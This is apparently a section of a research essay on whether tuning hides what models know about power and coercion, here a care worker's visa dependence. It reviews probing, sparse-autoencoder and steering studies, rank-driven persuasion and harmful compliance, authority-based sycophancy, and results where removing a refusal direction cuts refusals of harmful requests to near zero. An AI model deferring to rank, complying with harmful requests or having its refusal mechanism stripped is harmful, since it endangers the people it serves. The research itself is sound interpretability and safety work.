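Vijjini told PsyPost that AI systems learn social dynamics together with people's words. More specifically, the paper attributes the effects of rank on persuasion and harmful compliance mainly to pretraining and the context of the conversation, and only a little to later alignment. If that is right and also holds for advice, changing the rankings would do little for the care worker.

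The evidence comes from comparing two model families before and after tuning. The table shows the increase in persuasion and compliance from higher rank, in percentage points.

| Model | Persuasion | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, supervised | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Mistral 7B, preference-trained | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| OLMo 32B, supervised | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| OLMo 32B, preference-trained | 2.9 | 0.6 |

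The effects of rank were present before preference training and changed little during it, so preference training probably didn't create them in these two families. But even the first row for each family describes a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, and the example conversations used in that stage might have taught it to defer. The comparison therefore can't show whether the effects came from supervised fine-tuning or from pretraining.

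OpenHermes 2.5, the supervised version of Mistral, learned largely from text that GPT-4 had written, and GPT-4 had already been through preference training. The "before" model in this comparison may therefore already reflect another model's preference training.

Small changes between the two stages would also be hard to detect. With 1,000 conversations in each condition, preference training could double Mistral's 3.4-point persuasion gap and the change would still be within ordinary sampling error. The actual number of conversations is unclear. Vijjini and colleagues describe ten for each of 14 role pairs, which makes 140, or 110 without the three pairs they dropped, but neither total can produce a rate of 20.5%. GPT-5 also classified each persuasion attempt as successful or not, including attempts in its own conversations, and human annotators agreed with only about four in five of its labels.

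Pronoun use did change with preference training. In the supervised OLMo, higher-ranking speakers said "I" slightly more and "we" slightly less, the reverse of the human pattern. After preference training, the differences were about the same size but followed the human pattern. The researchers call this a mild strengthening, but that description fits only part of the result, because in Mistral the effect grew for "I" and shrank for "we".

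They also link the effects to model size. In their comparison, the persuasion gap falls from 6.1 points in Llama 8B to 1.6 in Llama 70B, from 4.7 in Qwen 7B to 1.8 in Qwen 72B, and from 4.1 in Mistral 7B to 3.3 in Mistral 24B. However, the paper's figures for some of these models differ from one place to another. In this table too, each cell has the lower rank first.

| Model and measure | Main results | Size comparison | Results at turn 5 |
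|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, persuasion | 16.9% / 18.5% | 16.9% / 18.5% | 16.9% / 22.5% |
| Llama 70B, compliance | 5.8% / 7.9% | 5.8% / 6.9% | 5.8% / 7.9% |
| Qwen 7B, persuasion | 25.0% / 30.9% | 23.4% / 28.1% | 25.0% / 30.9% |
| Qwen 7B, compliance | 8.1% / 11.5% | 5.5% / 7.3% | 8.1% / 11.5% |

The discrepancies matter most for Llama. If 22.5% is right, the Llama models provide almost no evidence that size reduces the effect of rank. The persuasion gap would be 5.6 points for the larger model and 6.1 for the smaller one, and the compliance gaps in the main results are 2.1 and 2.0 points respectively. For Qwen, the direction of the difference is the same whichever figures are right, but how large the difference is depends on them.

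The paper reports results only for the supervised and preference-trained versions of OLMo 32B, but testing the base version also looks feasible. The Allen Institute publishes it, and the paper's footnote on OLMo gives its identifier. A base model can act out these conversations by continuing a transcript that starts with the speakers' names and ranks. If the base model already shows the persuasion gap of about 2.7 points, the case for pretraining as the source becomes much stronger. If it shows no gap, supervised fine-tuning is the likelier source. Detecting a gap that small with reasonable confidence would take about 3,500 conversations at each rank.

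## Looking for the concepts inside the model

A tuned model's answers can't show whether tuning removed what the base model had learned about the care worker's visa or only stopped the model from using it. The model's activations can help settle this, but outsiders can examine them only in open models such as Llama and OLMo, not in GPT-5 or Claude.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

A transformer processes text in layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token, and the next layer updates the list. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. This list is the activation, h. A linear probe is a second list of the same length, w, which gives each of those numbers a weight. Multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results gives a score:

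s = h · w

To find w for dependency, the experimenter gives the model many stories, labels each visa as tied or free, and records the activation h at a chosen layer and token. A fitting procedure then finds weights that give tied visas high scores and free ones low scores. A simpler method sets w to the average activation for tied visas minus the average for free ones. Either way, w defines a direction, and s measures how far an activation lies along it. The experimenter then judges w by how well it separates tied visas from free ones in stories that weren't used to find it.

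If a probe passes this test, a weighted sum of the activations can pick out the information, but the model may not use it. A probe could probably also detect whether the story opens with "I" or "My", which has no bearing on the advice. A probe can also fail when the information is present, because the information may be at another layer or token, or in a form that no weighted sum can separate.

A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into parts. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation from only a few of them:

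h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a feature's direction, and each z measures how active that feature is. Nearly all the z values are zero. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most and give it a name. One feature might respond to visas and another to unpaid work. The decomposition is approximate, and the names are guesses about what the texts have in common.

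Steering tests whether a direction affects the text. The experimenter changes h to h + αv while the model writes, where v is a direction and α is the strength of the push. The weights of a probe can serve as v, as *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) describes. The experimenter can also remove a direction by subtracting the part of h that lies along it. If a push along the dependency direction makes the model mention the visa, and an equally strong push in a random direction does not, the dependency direction affects what the model writes. Experimenters choose α largely by trial and error, and *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that little theory guides the choice.

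### Partisanship before and after tuning

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) gives the fullest comparison of a value-laden concept before and after tuning. It examines American party politics in the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, using a probe that Tam had built in earlier work from the tuned model's activations and 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. At layer 18 the probe reached an AUC of 0.935, which means that it scores a random Republican tweet higher than a random Democratic one 93.5% of the time.

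Tam then gave both versions 84 sentence openings, from "Abortion access in America should be..." to "The best way to cook a steak is...", and scored each version's activations with this probe. Positive scores are on the Republican side.

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest score | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Average | 0.101 | 0.169 |
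| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |

The texts changed in a similar way. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", while the tuned model described the proposal. The base model continued a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the organisation's own voice, while the tuned model listed its positions. Both models gave similar advice about steak.

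Next, Tam trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features on the tweets' activations, allowing 64 features to be active at a time. Tam read the top 30 tweets for each of the features that best separated the parties, and found five with recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or progressive advocacy. These five were occasionally active in the base model, but in the tuned model none was active on any of the 84 prompts.

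The tuned model's answers were balanced, although its average score of 0.169 would suggest a lean to the right. Much of the variable part of that score came from a feature whose top tweets shared a format, numbered items and cited sources, rather than a policy. Republicans had written 18 of those 20 or so tweets, so the probe had partly learned to treat formal lists as Republican. Similarly, if the stories with tied visas sound more like legal documents, a dependency probe may learn to detect legal writing instead of dependency.

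Finally, Tam steered both models along two of the policy features, three style features and the probe's direction. When steered towards anti-Biden rhetoric, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the tuned model still explained what the programmes are meant to do. Tam concludes that tuning left the partisan structure in place but stopped it from affecting the text the model writes, so the model's neutrality is "functional, not structural". The same result for power would strongly support the tuning explanation.

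### How far the result holds

The best evidence that tuning didn't erase partisanship is the AUC of 0.935, which comes from the tuned model and shows that its activations clearly encode the party when the text is partisan. The comparison with the base model is much weaker evidence, because Tam scored the base model with a probe trained on the tuned one. Tam acknowledges in a footnote that the base model's scores therefore can't be read as partisan positions.

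The base model's score of 1.253 for the Heritage Foundation is probably too high to be explained by conservatism alone. Republican tweets averaged 0.080 with a standard deviation of 0.097, so the score is about 12 standard deviations above the average Republican tweet. The range of scores fell from 1.753 in the base model to 0.4 in the tuned model, which shows that the tuned model's activations vary less along one line, but we can't tell how much of the base model's variation was political.

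The prompt format might also narrow the range. Tuned models normally receive a message wrapped in markers that show where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. If Tam used this format and took the activation at the last token, the tuned model's last token was the same marker for all 84 prompts, while the base model's was a different word each time. Identical last tokens would tend to produce similar activations, however tuning had changed the model's representation of politics. Giving both models exactly the same text would rule out this explanation.

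Tam stresses that the five policy features were at zero in the tuned model, not just weaker. But this kind of autoencoder sets every feature outside the top 64 to zero, so a feature that had only weakened to 65th place would look the same as one that had vanished. The labels are also uncertain, and Tam describes the labelling as interpretive. The feature that Tam identified with social justice was also active on prompts about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car. A stricter test would have several people name each feature without knowing which party's tweets activate it more, then check whether those names predict what activates it in new text.

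In the steering results, the push appears to have moved both models' internal states equally but changed only the base model's text. The equal movement is not evidence that the partisan structure survived tuning, because adding αv to any activation changes its score by α(v · w), whatever the model has learned.

Even the change in the base model's text is partly doubtful. Without steering, the model already wrote that diversity programmes were "not only a good idea" and that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege". Steering it towards progressive advocacy produced much the same openings, with more detail. Steering it towards anti-Biden rhetoric produced a clear reversal, but steering of equal strength in a random direction might also have disrupted the text, and Tam did not include that comparison.

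In Tam's earlier work, pushing the tuned model along the full partisan direction reversed its stance on some prompts. Tam reasonably cites this as a sign that the neutrality is fragile, but it also means that the direction can still affect the tuned model's text. Steering with single features may have been too weak to show this. The same α can be a large change for one model and a small one for the other if their activations differ in size.

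Tam also warns that the mechanism may not carry over to other models. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and its tuning used no reinforcement learning. Partisanship is also a very different kind of concept from power. A tweet's vocabulary and tone often reveal its author's party, whereas the care worker's dependence is a relation between two people that a reader has to infer from several facts. Developers also deliberately train models to be politically balanced, but they presumably don't intend them to ignore visas.

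### Whether tuning is a surface layer

In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human ratings produce a different model, because they change the same weights that hold its knowledge and skills. Lin therefore calls it a mistake to see tuning as adding a removable safety filter to a neutral core, a view close to the idea of a mask over an intact structure. The model wasn't neutral before tuning either, because the training text already reflected its writers' norms and omissions.

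Lin is right about the weights, but this doesn't settle what happened to any particular concept, because training can alter millions of weights and still leave a direction readable. Tam does not claim that the base model was neutral. The two disagree mainly about how much of the model changes, and Tam's figures partly support Lin. Across the 84 prompts, the tuned model used 244 distinct features and the base model used 706. On a typical prompt, only 18 of the 64 active features were the same in both. That is a lot of change if tuning only adds a mask, although the prompt format could account for some of it.

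Lin's account of DeepSeek-R1, an open model from China, falls between the two positions. The company's app blocks politically sensitive topics with external filters, but part of the censorship is in the model's weights. Independent groups have reduced that part by training the model further or editing its weights, and they report that the model kept most of its other abilities. Lin concludes that the censorship is more than a removable layer but isn't permanent. The need to change the weights is evidence against a simple filter, and the surviving abilities suggest that tuning didn't rebuild the whole model.

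Du, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* that tuning can preserve one direction and replace another in the same model. They also used Llama 3.1 8B, but they found the directions separately in the base model, the supervised version and the final tuned version. The first direction, truthfulness, separates true statements from false ones. A probe trained on the base model worked about as well on the final model as one trained on the final model itself. On statements about cities, the two probes classified 95.9% and 94.7% correctly. Steering the final model with the base model's direction was also about as effective as steering it with its own.

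For refusal, by contrast, tuning seems to have built a new mechanism rather than strengthening the old one. The final model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction cut this to 1%, but removing the base model's refusal direction cut it only to 95%. On harmless requests, adding the final model's own direction made it refuse 100% of the time, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8% of the time. The base model's direction did cause refusals in the base model itself, where adding it raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%.

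So whether tuning changes only the surface of a model depends on the concept. We might expect the care worker's dependence to behave like truthfulness, because it is a fact about her situation, and the decision to mention it to behave like refusal, because it is part of how the assistant responds. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found this split for harmful requests. At the end of the user's instruction, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, and at the markers that follow it, by whether the model would refuse. Removing those markers reduced refusals of harmful requests from 96% to 59% in one Llama 3 model. If dependence works the same way, the model could represent the care worker's dependence on her visa by the end of the story and select the boundaries answer a few tokens later. This is only an analogy, but it is a reason to take readings in both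 places.

### Status, authority, oppression and harm

There doesn't seem to be a published probe for dependency, threat or coercion. The closest concept that researchers have probed is probably oppression. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on three base models from the Allen Institute, including OLMo-2 1B. The six probes covered the six categories of a theory of moral judgement, which include liberty against oppression and authority against subversion. Each probe was trained on 32 pairs of sentences, with each pair made up of a sentence with moral content and a neutral sentence of similar length and topic.

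The probe results don't rule out the limit explanation, even though every probe reached 100% accuracy at its best layer. Each test used only 8 to 16 sentences, and a perfect score on 8 is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 63%. The probes also scored well above chance at the first layer, before the model has done much to combine words, so they may have detected words that tend to occur in sentences about oppression. Telling an oppressive act from a neutral one is also much easier than telling a visa that ties a worker to one employer from one that doesn't.

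The directions are more informative than the accuracy. The six moral directions were moderately similar to one another, with an average cosine of 0.26, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Reblitz-Richardson ran the same test on six non-moral concepts, including tense and topic, and their average was 0.013. The base model therefore seems to have something like a shared signal for moral content, plus a separate signal for each kind. A probe for coercion could easily pick up the shared signal and respond to any wrongdoing. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reduces this risk by contrasting each moral category with the others or with ordinary social norms. A coercion probe would need contrast stories about theft or lying, where somebody does wrong without threatening anyone.

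Research on rank has looked further into causes. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026, *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*) gave three small tuned models medical exam questions with a hint endorsing a wrong answer. The hint came from a first-year student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a qualified physician. On questions the models had answered correctly without a hint, the physician's hint reduced accuracy to between 15% and 34%, and the drop was smaller with each step down in rank. The prompts did not tell the models how to rank the four sources.

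Joswin and colleagues trained probes to read the correct answer from a model without a hint, then used them when a hint was present. On questions where Gemma 2 9B changed its answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% after a late layer. Chance would be 25%, so the probes were mostly reading the wrong answer from the hint. "Overwritten near the end" describes this better than the paper's term, "erased", because the probes could still read the correct answer before that layer, and late layers mostly prepare the next token. An experimenter who probed only the last few layers for the care worker's visa could wrongly conclude that the model had never represented it.

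In their steering experiments, they took the change in activation that the physician's hint had caused for each question and added it while the model answered the same question without the hint. This produced the hinted answer in 63% to 82% of cases. When they averaged the changes over all questions, the average had no more effect than a random push. So the changes were specific to each question, and they had found no general direction for authority. A vector taken from one story about a visa might likewise contain mostly the details of that story.

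Several other studies examine concepts related to social status, but none examines how a model represents power. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) found that the main axes among a model's directions for personality traits match warmth and competence, the two dimensions on which people tend to judge one another. Competence is related to status, but a very competent carer can still depend on her employer. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) includes a dimension called dominance, meaning a feeling of control rather than control over somebody else. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) breaks a complex emotion into parts, one of which is superiority. *Same Lesson, Different Story* (2026) scores characters for power, but it applies a separate embedding model to the finished stories, so the scores describe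 the text and not the activations of the model that wrote it.

Some of this work shows that models can contain information that their answers leave out. In *Artificial Impressions* (2025), the best probes for the warmth and competence of a message were more accurate than both the models' answers to direct questions and a classifier that only counted words. Part of that advantage may come from the labelled examples that the probes learned from. Developers of current commercial models can look inside them too. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A representation of fear might respond to the care worker's story, but fear and dependency can each occur without the other.

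The clearest example of probes failing on new data comes from research on harmful requests. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes correctly classified over 98% of held-out requests from the same datasets, but their accuracy often fell sharply on new datasets. One probe on Llama 3.1 70B flagged 0.4% of the harmful requests in one new set and 5.4% of the harmless requests in another, so it did worse than guessing.

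Wang and colleagues then examined what the probes had learned. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original data. When the researchers changed requests such as "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread", the probes still classified between 63% and 92% of the new versions as harmful. When they also removed the phrasing typical of harmful requests, the probes classified most of the new versions as harmless. The models may well have a better representation of harm than these probes found, but the original accuracy of 98% showed only that harmful and harmless requests in those datasets are worded differently.

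### An experiment on dependency and coercion

For dependency, the hardest part is writing stories whose words don't give away the answer. In an ordinary minimal pair, one version contains "tied" and the other "free", and a probe could succeed by detecting that word. Exchanging people's roles avoids this:

- Hale sponsors her visa and Okafor teaches her English. Most evenings, Hale asks her to stay late, unpaid.
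- Okafor sponsors her visa and Hale teaches her English. Most evenings, Hale asks her to stay late, unpaid.

Her right to stay depends on the person asking only in the first version, though both versions contain the same words. Okafor should be the one asking in half of the pairs, because otherwise a probe could succeed by detecting the phrase "Hale sponsors". With this change, a probe can succeed only if the model has combined two facts from different sentences. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports that linear probes can recover the subject and object of a sentence from a model's activations, so the information the model needs to combine should be there. If the dependency becomes readable only in the middle layers, that is good evidence that the model has inferred it from the story.

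A probe for coercion needs its own pairs of stories, in which the dependency stays the same. Suppose the employer has promised to send off her renewal form. In one version he says "If you go out tonight, I won't have time for your form", and in the other "If I go out tonight, I won't have time for your form". In the first, he threatens to break his promise unless she obeys, which would leave her worse off than he promised. In the second, he only tells her that his own plans may keep him from sending the form. Other stories should contain a threat from somebody she doesn't depend on, such as a stranger in the street, so that the experimenter can tell whether the probe detects coercion or dependency.

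The experimenter should give the base and tuned models identical plain text and take readings at the end of the story, before any question. A second set of readings, after the question and the chat markers, would show whether the signal fades by the time the tuned model starts its answer. The experimenter should choose the layer using one set of stories and measure accuracy on another, because the best of 32 layers will look good partly by luck. With 400 test stories, the margin of error is at most about 5 percentage points.

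The experimenter should train a separate probe on each model and also apply the base model's probe to the tuned model, as Du and colleagues did.

| Base probe on base model | Tuned probe on tuned model | Base probe on tuned model | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | Tuning kept the representation, so the omission arises later |
| Works | Works | Fails | The information survives in a different form |
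| Works | Fails | Fails | Tuning removed the information or made it hard to read |
| Fails | Works | Fails | Tuning added the information or made it easier to read |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Neither model carries it in a form this probe can read |

The result in the last row fits the limit and data explanations equally well, unless the same probe also fails on familiar kinds of dependence, such as a child's dependence on a parent.

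Control labels show how well a probe can do when there is no concept to find. A linear probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred stories, so its accuracy on the training stories means very little. The experimenter can label each household by coin toss, apply that label to every story about the household, and train another probe on the results. This probe should do no better than chance on new households. If it does, information has leaked between the training and test stories. A second useful control is a true but irrelevant label, such as which of the two people owns a bicycle. If a probe can detect who owns the bicycle as easily as it detects the visa detail, then detecting the visa detail shows that the model represents details of the story, but not that it gives this one any special importance.

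Researchers should then test the probe on kinds of dependence that weren't in its training data, such as a tenant and a landlord or a small country and its creditor. Some of the new stories should contain threatening words but no dependence, such as a chess game in which one player threatens the other's queen. AUC or d′ is a better measure here than accuracy, because a probe may still rank new stories correctly even if all its scores have shifted up or down. If the probe works on countries but not on carers, that would favour the data explanation.

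Steering would test whether any of this affects the advice. The dependency direction comes from stories that differ in who sponsors the visa, and the mention direction comes from answers to the same story that do and don't mention the visa. Steering the tuned model along the mention direction should show whether it has information that it normally leaves out. In the earlier invented case, the tuned model mentions the dependency in 20% of the stories that contain it and in 3% of those that don't (d′ about 1.0). If steering raises these figures to 60% and 22%, d′ is unchanged and the model has only become more likely to mention dependency, whether or not the story contains it. If they become 60% and 3%, d′ rises to about 2.1, so the model must have had information about the visa that its usual answers didn't use.

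The dependency direction needs the opposite test. Removing it should make the model worse at answering a cued question about the visa, but no worse at one about the bicycle. If the probe detects dependency well but removing the direction changes nothing, the model probably relies on other activations when it answers. Both tests should use directions averaged over many stories and apply them to new ones. They should also try several strengths, scaled to the size of each model's activations, and include random directions for comparison. Somebody should also read the steered answers, because strong enough steering can make a model mention almost anything, including visas, in text that no longer makes sense.

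## Tracing and changing the training data

When a probe finds no sign of the care worker's dependence in either the base or the tuned model, changing the training text can help show whether the text or the architecture is the cause. The text could be at fault in four ways, each of which should produce a different pattern of errors. It could contain hardly any coercion. It could contain plenty that is only implicit, because people seldom write down a threat that both sides understand. Developers could have filtered coercion out along with violent and abusive text. Or most of the people who wrote about coercion could have had reasons to distort it, either because they were powerful and stood to gain by playing it down or because they were outraged and inclined to exaggerate it.

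| Fault in the text | Errors to expect |
|---|---|
| Coercion is absent | The model does badly on cued questions too, and about as badly with an explicit threat as with a hint |
| Coercion is tacit | The model recognises "work Sunday or I'll cancel your visa" but misses a remark about paperwork |
| Filters removed it | The model does worst on violence and sexual abuse, and better on wages and leases |
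| The powerful wrote most of it | The model describes the arrangement as an employer or a ministry would, and its answers vary with the language of the question |
| The outraged wrote most of it | The model predicts too much anger and punishment, above all for small offences |

### Whether coercion is missing

Complete absence is the least likely of these. Sornette and colleagues argue that training text is full of coercion and unequal bargaining. They base this on the anthropologist Alan Fiske's theory that people deal with one another in four basic ways: by sharing, by rank, by taking equal turns, and by price. Blackmail combines rank and price, since one party can impose terms, as a superior can, and names a price. Sornette and colleagues place it on a continuum with coercive labour practices, debt traps and take-it-or-leave-it contracts. They also say that documents such as treaties and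 debt restructurings make up "a substantial fraction" of political and economic text.

This argument rests on theory and familiar examples, not a count of documents. It's plausible, but the examples fit the tacit version of the data explanation at least as well as they fit the claim that models learn coercion from such text. A treaty signed under threat of invasion usually records that the parties agree, and the paper describes these documents as giving coercion a contractual form. So a collection of text could contain many coerced agreements but very few sentences about who threatened whom. The care worker's contract would list her hours, pay and room, and a model trained on ten thousand such contracts might learn only the usual terms of live-in care, such as the provision of a room.

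A useful count would therefore have to separate documents that describe coercion from those that resulted from it. This is feasible for OLMo because its developers publish its training text. A researcher could draw a random sample of pages about live-in work and have two people record whether each page says what would follow a refusal, and who is speaking. Searching for words such as "threat" or "leverage" would not be enough, because keyword searches can overcount. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) searched two billion image captions for words to do with counting and found them in 8.8%. After checking a sample by hand, they estimated the true figure at 1.7%.

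### What people leave unsaid

Reporting bias is the difference between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In a well-known example from 2013, Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme pointed out that the phrase "people murder" is more common in text than "people breathe". Everybody knows that people breathe, so there's no reason to write it down. Similarly, two carers on sponsored visas can discuss their employers all evening without explaining why they don't leave, because both already know the reason.

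Kamath and colleagues studied the same habit in captions. A person who photographs a cat to the left of a dog writes "a cat and a dog", because the position rarely matters. They estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a very large public set, describe where one thing is in relation to another, while the word "black" alone appears in 3.2%. Models trained on LAION scored between 26% and 31% on a four-option test of position, where guessing would give 25%. Across 32 such models, neither more data nor more parameters helped with position. Adding captions translated from other languages didn't help either. They conclude that scale won't fix the problem, because a larger collection of captions reflects the same habits.

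Asking explicitly for the missing information did help. The researchers gave paid annotators the same 100 photographs with different instructions. Under ordinary instructions, 2% of the captions said that something was absent and 2% mentioned what came before or after. When the instructions asked for these things, the shares rose to 52% and 44%. Requiring longer captions only produced more of what people already tended to mention. Similarly, someone studying carers who asked them for longer diaries would probably get more about the cooking. To learn what keeps a carer from refusing, they would have to ask her what she thinks would happen if she refused.

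Kamath and colleagues then fine-tuned a model on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, and it scored 54.4% on a counting test. Fine-tuning on a control set of the same size with 6.9% counting gave 50.7%. They take this as evidence that the architecture doesn't prevent a model from learning to count, but a difference of 3.7 points on 507 questions could be due to chance. Molmo, an open model whose developers had asked annotators to count things, provides stronger evidence, scoring 78% to 84%. The best closed models they tested, all from 2024 or earlier, scored above 90% on position, but nobody outside the companies knows what text those models were trained on.

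Earlier work on language models suggests that such gaps may not be permanent. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) concluded from tests on colour that reporting bias inherently limits models trained only on text. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked much larger models for the typical colours of objects and found that they could overcome some kinds of reporting bias. Kamath and colleagues suggest why colour is an easy case. Black looks much the same on a shoe and on a horse, so a model can learn it from one and apply it to the other, but "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam". Dependence may be an intermediate case. Texts about visas and gambling debts share little vocabulary, but the relation is the same in Emerson's terms, so a model that had learned it from one could apply it to the other.

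Reporting bias can also make a model exaggerate punishment. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), text over-represents rare and newsworthy events, and models only partly correct for this. As an invented example, suppose that 50 of every 1,000 carers who refuse an extra evening lose their jobs. If half of those 50 write about it, and 2% of the other 950 do, the written accounts will describe 25 refusals that led to dismissal and 19 that didn't. A model that estimated the risk of dismissal from these accounts alone would put it at 57%, when the true rate is 5%.

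So a single habit of writers could cause both measured errors. Writers record almost nothing about carers who comply because they have no choice, so a model trained on their text would leave that dependence out of its explanations. Its predictions would also be too grim, because writers record much more about carers who refuse and suffer for it. People who rely on others' words make similar mistakes. The same paper mentions research in which blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals matched the inadequate information in what sighted people say.

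Newsworthiness, however, should make models over-predict drastic penalties, such as dismissal or deportation, while outrage should make them over-predict contempt, even for something as minor as a flatmate's dirty dishes. The over-predicted sanctions in NormReact included a lot of gossip and anger over minor offences. Such reactions rarely make the news, so outrage seems the better explanation there. To test this with the care worker example, researchers could ask a model for the probability of each penalty separately and compare its answers with what happened to real carers who refused.

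### What filters remove

Developers delete some text before training, and outsiders mostly can't find out what. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists several leading developers that have mentioned filtering harmful content, and reports that none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. There doesn't seem to be a published audit of how such filters affect writing about coercion, though one would be very useful.

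O'Brien and colleagues' filter shows how blunt the method can be. They wanted to remove biology that might help someone make a weapon, so they first flagged any document with two or more terms from a list. In the last phase of the training text, this flagged 9.36% of documents. A small trained classifier then checked the flagged documents and cleared nearly half, which left 4.96% of documents to remove. The researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little, which is sensible for pathogens. A list of words about violence and trafficking could do more damage, because a charity's guide to leaving a violent household uses many of the same words as a text that celebrates the violence.

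Anyone could audit a public filter for this by collecting tribunal judgments about unpaid carers, charity guides, posts by carers and recruitment agencies' brochures, running the filter on them, and comparing how much of each kind it keeps. If it keeps the brochures but drops the judgments, it has removed the carers' accounts along with the abusive text.

Removing unpleasant text may also leave a model with a poorer grasp of what the text was about. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this with toxic language. They started with a tiny artificial model that had to represent 12 features in a space of 4 dimensions, so that the features' directions had to overlap. They defined the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other:

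E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, over all j other than i

Each v is a direction of length 1, so E is 0 when a feature is perpendicular to all the others and 1 when it lies on the same line as another feature. Features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, and became less so as the researchers added data about them. In a real model, an entangled concept would be hard to adjust without affecting others.

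They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus a share of posts, from 0% to 25%, from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. Probes for toxicity were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the 25% model than in the model with none, and more of the 25% model's components were especially good at detecting toxicity. The base models wrote more toxic text as the share of 4chan rose. But when the researchers steered the models away from toxicity, those trained on a moderate share of 4chan wrote less toxic text than the one trained on none. With very large shares, the steered models became more toxic again.

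For coercion, this suggests that a developer who deletes descriptions of abuse might get a model that is worse at recognising abuse and harder to correct afterwards. The evidence is still thin. The 25% model was also trained on about 5.6 billion more tokens than the model with no 4chan data, so the extra text, whatever it contained, may partly explain its better probes. Adding an equal amount of harmless forum posts instead would be a good control. Insults are also explicit, so a model could learn to recognise the abuse on 4chan and still miss the coercion in a polite remark about sponsorship paperwork.

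### Text written by the powerful

State control of the media is the best-documented case of power shaping what models learn. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this influence from the training text to the models' answers, mostly for China. They began with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had either scripted for newspapers or selected for an official app. They compared these with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training set, and counted a match when two documents shared many five-word sequences.

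Official wording matched 1.64% of the documents, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the official wording.

Companies don't publish the training data for their commercial models, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it in the models' output. They gave each model the first ten words of distinctive 20-word official phrases. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, which suggests that they had seen them in training. This method relies on matching words the model wrote, so it can't directly trace an omission such as the missing sentence about the visa. The nearest equivalent would be to search an open training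 set for letters like the care worker's and see how often the replies mention the sponsor.

A match doesn't show that the text changed the answers. To test this, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on little Chinese text, and trained separate versions further on one of three sets of documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates, or random Chinese web text. They then gave every version the same kind of tuning in English and asked 144 questions about Chinese politics. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answer in Chinese was more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets moved the answers in the same direction, but less.

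One of their examples comes close to an omission of power. They asked each version of the model whether China is an autocracy. The original answered yes and added that power is concentrated in the central government. After training on 64,000 random web documents, the model still answered yes. After the same number of unscripted state news articles, it called the system a hybrid. After 64,000 scripted articles, it called China a democracy that fully reflects the will of the people and no longer mentioned the concentration of power. The architecture and tuning procedure were the same throughout, so the difference came from the text.

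The researchers picked that example to illustrate the change. Across all 144 questions, they measured how favourable the answers were, and an unfavourable answer can still leave out who can punish whom. They also say they don't know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training, but their other evidence is consistent with an effect in commercial models. Nine assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose it about half the time. Across 37 countries with a language spoken mostly within their borders, models' answers in that language also tended to be more favourable to the government where the press was less free.

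The same design would suit the care worker's case. One copy of a base model would get extra training on agency brochures and employers' guides, another on carers' own accounts, and a third on random text of equal length. All three would then get the same tuning and answer her open question. If training on carers' accounts reduced omissions for tenants and debtors as well as for carers, that would strongly support the data explanation.

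The amount of state-controlled text in a model's training data depends heavily on the language. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, another public training set, for pages from state-funded and state-run media, a category that includes the BBC. Among the English pages they found, the share from outlets under state editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The researchers attribute the most recent jump to independent outlets starting to block the programs that collect web pages.

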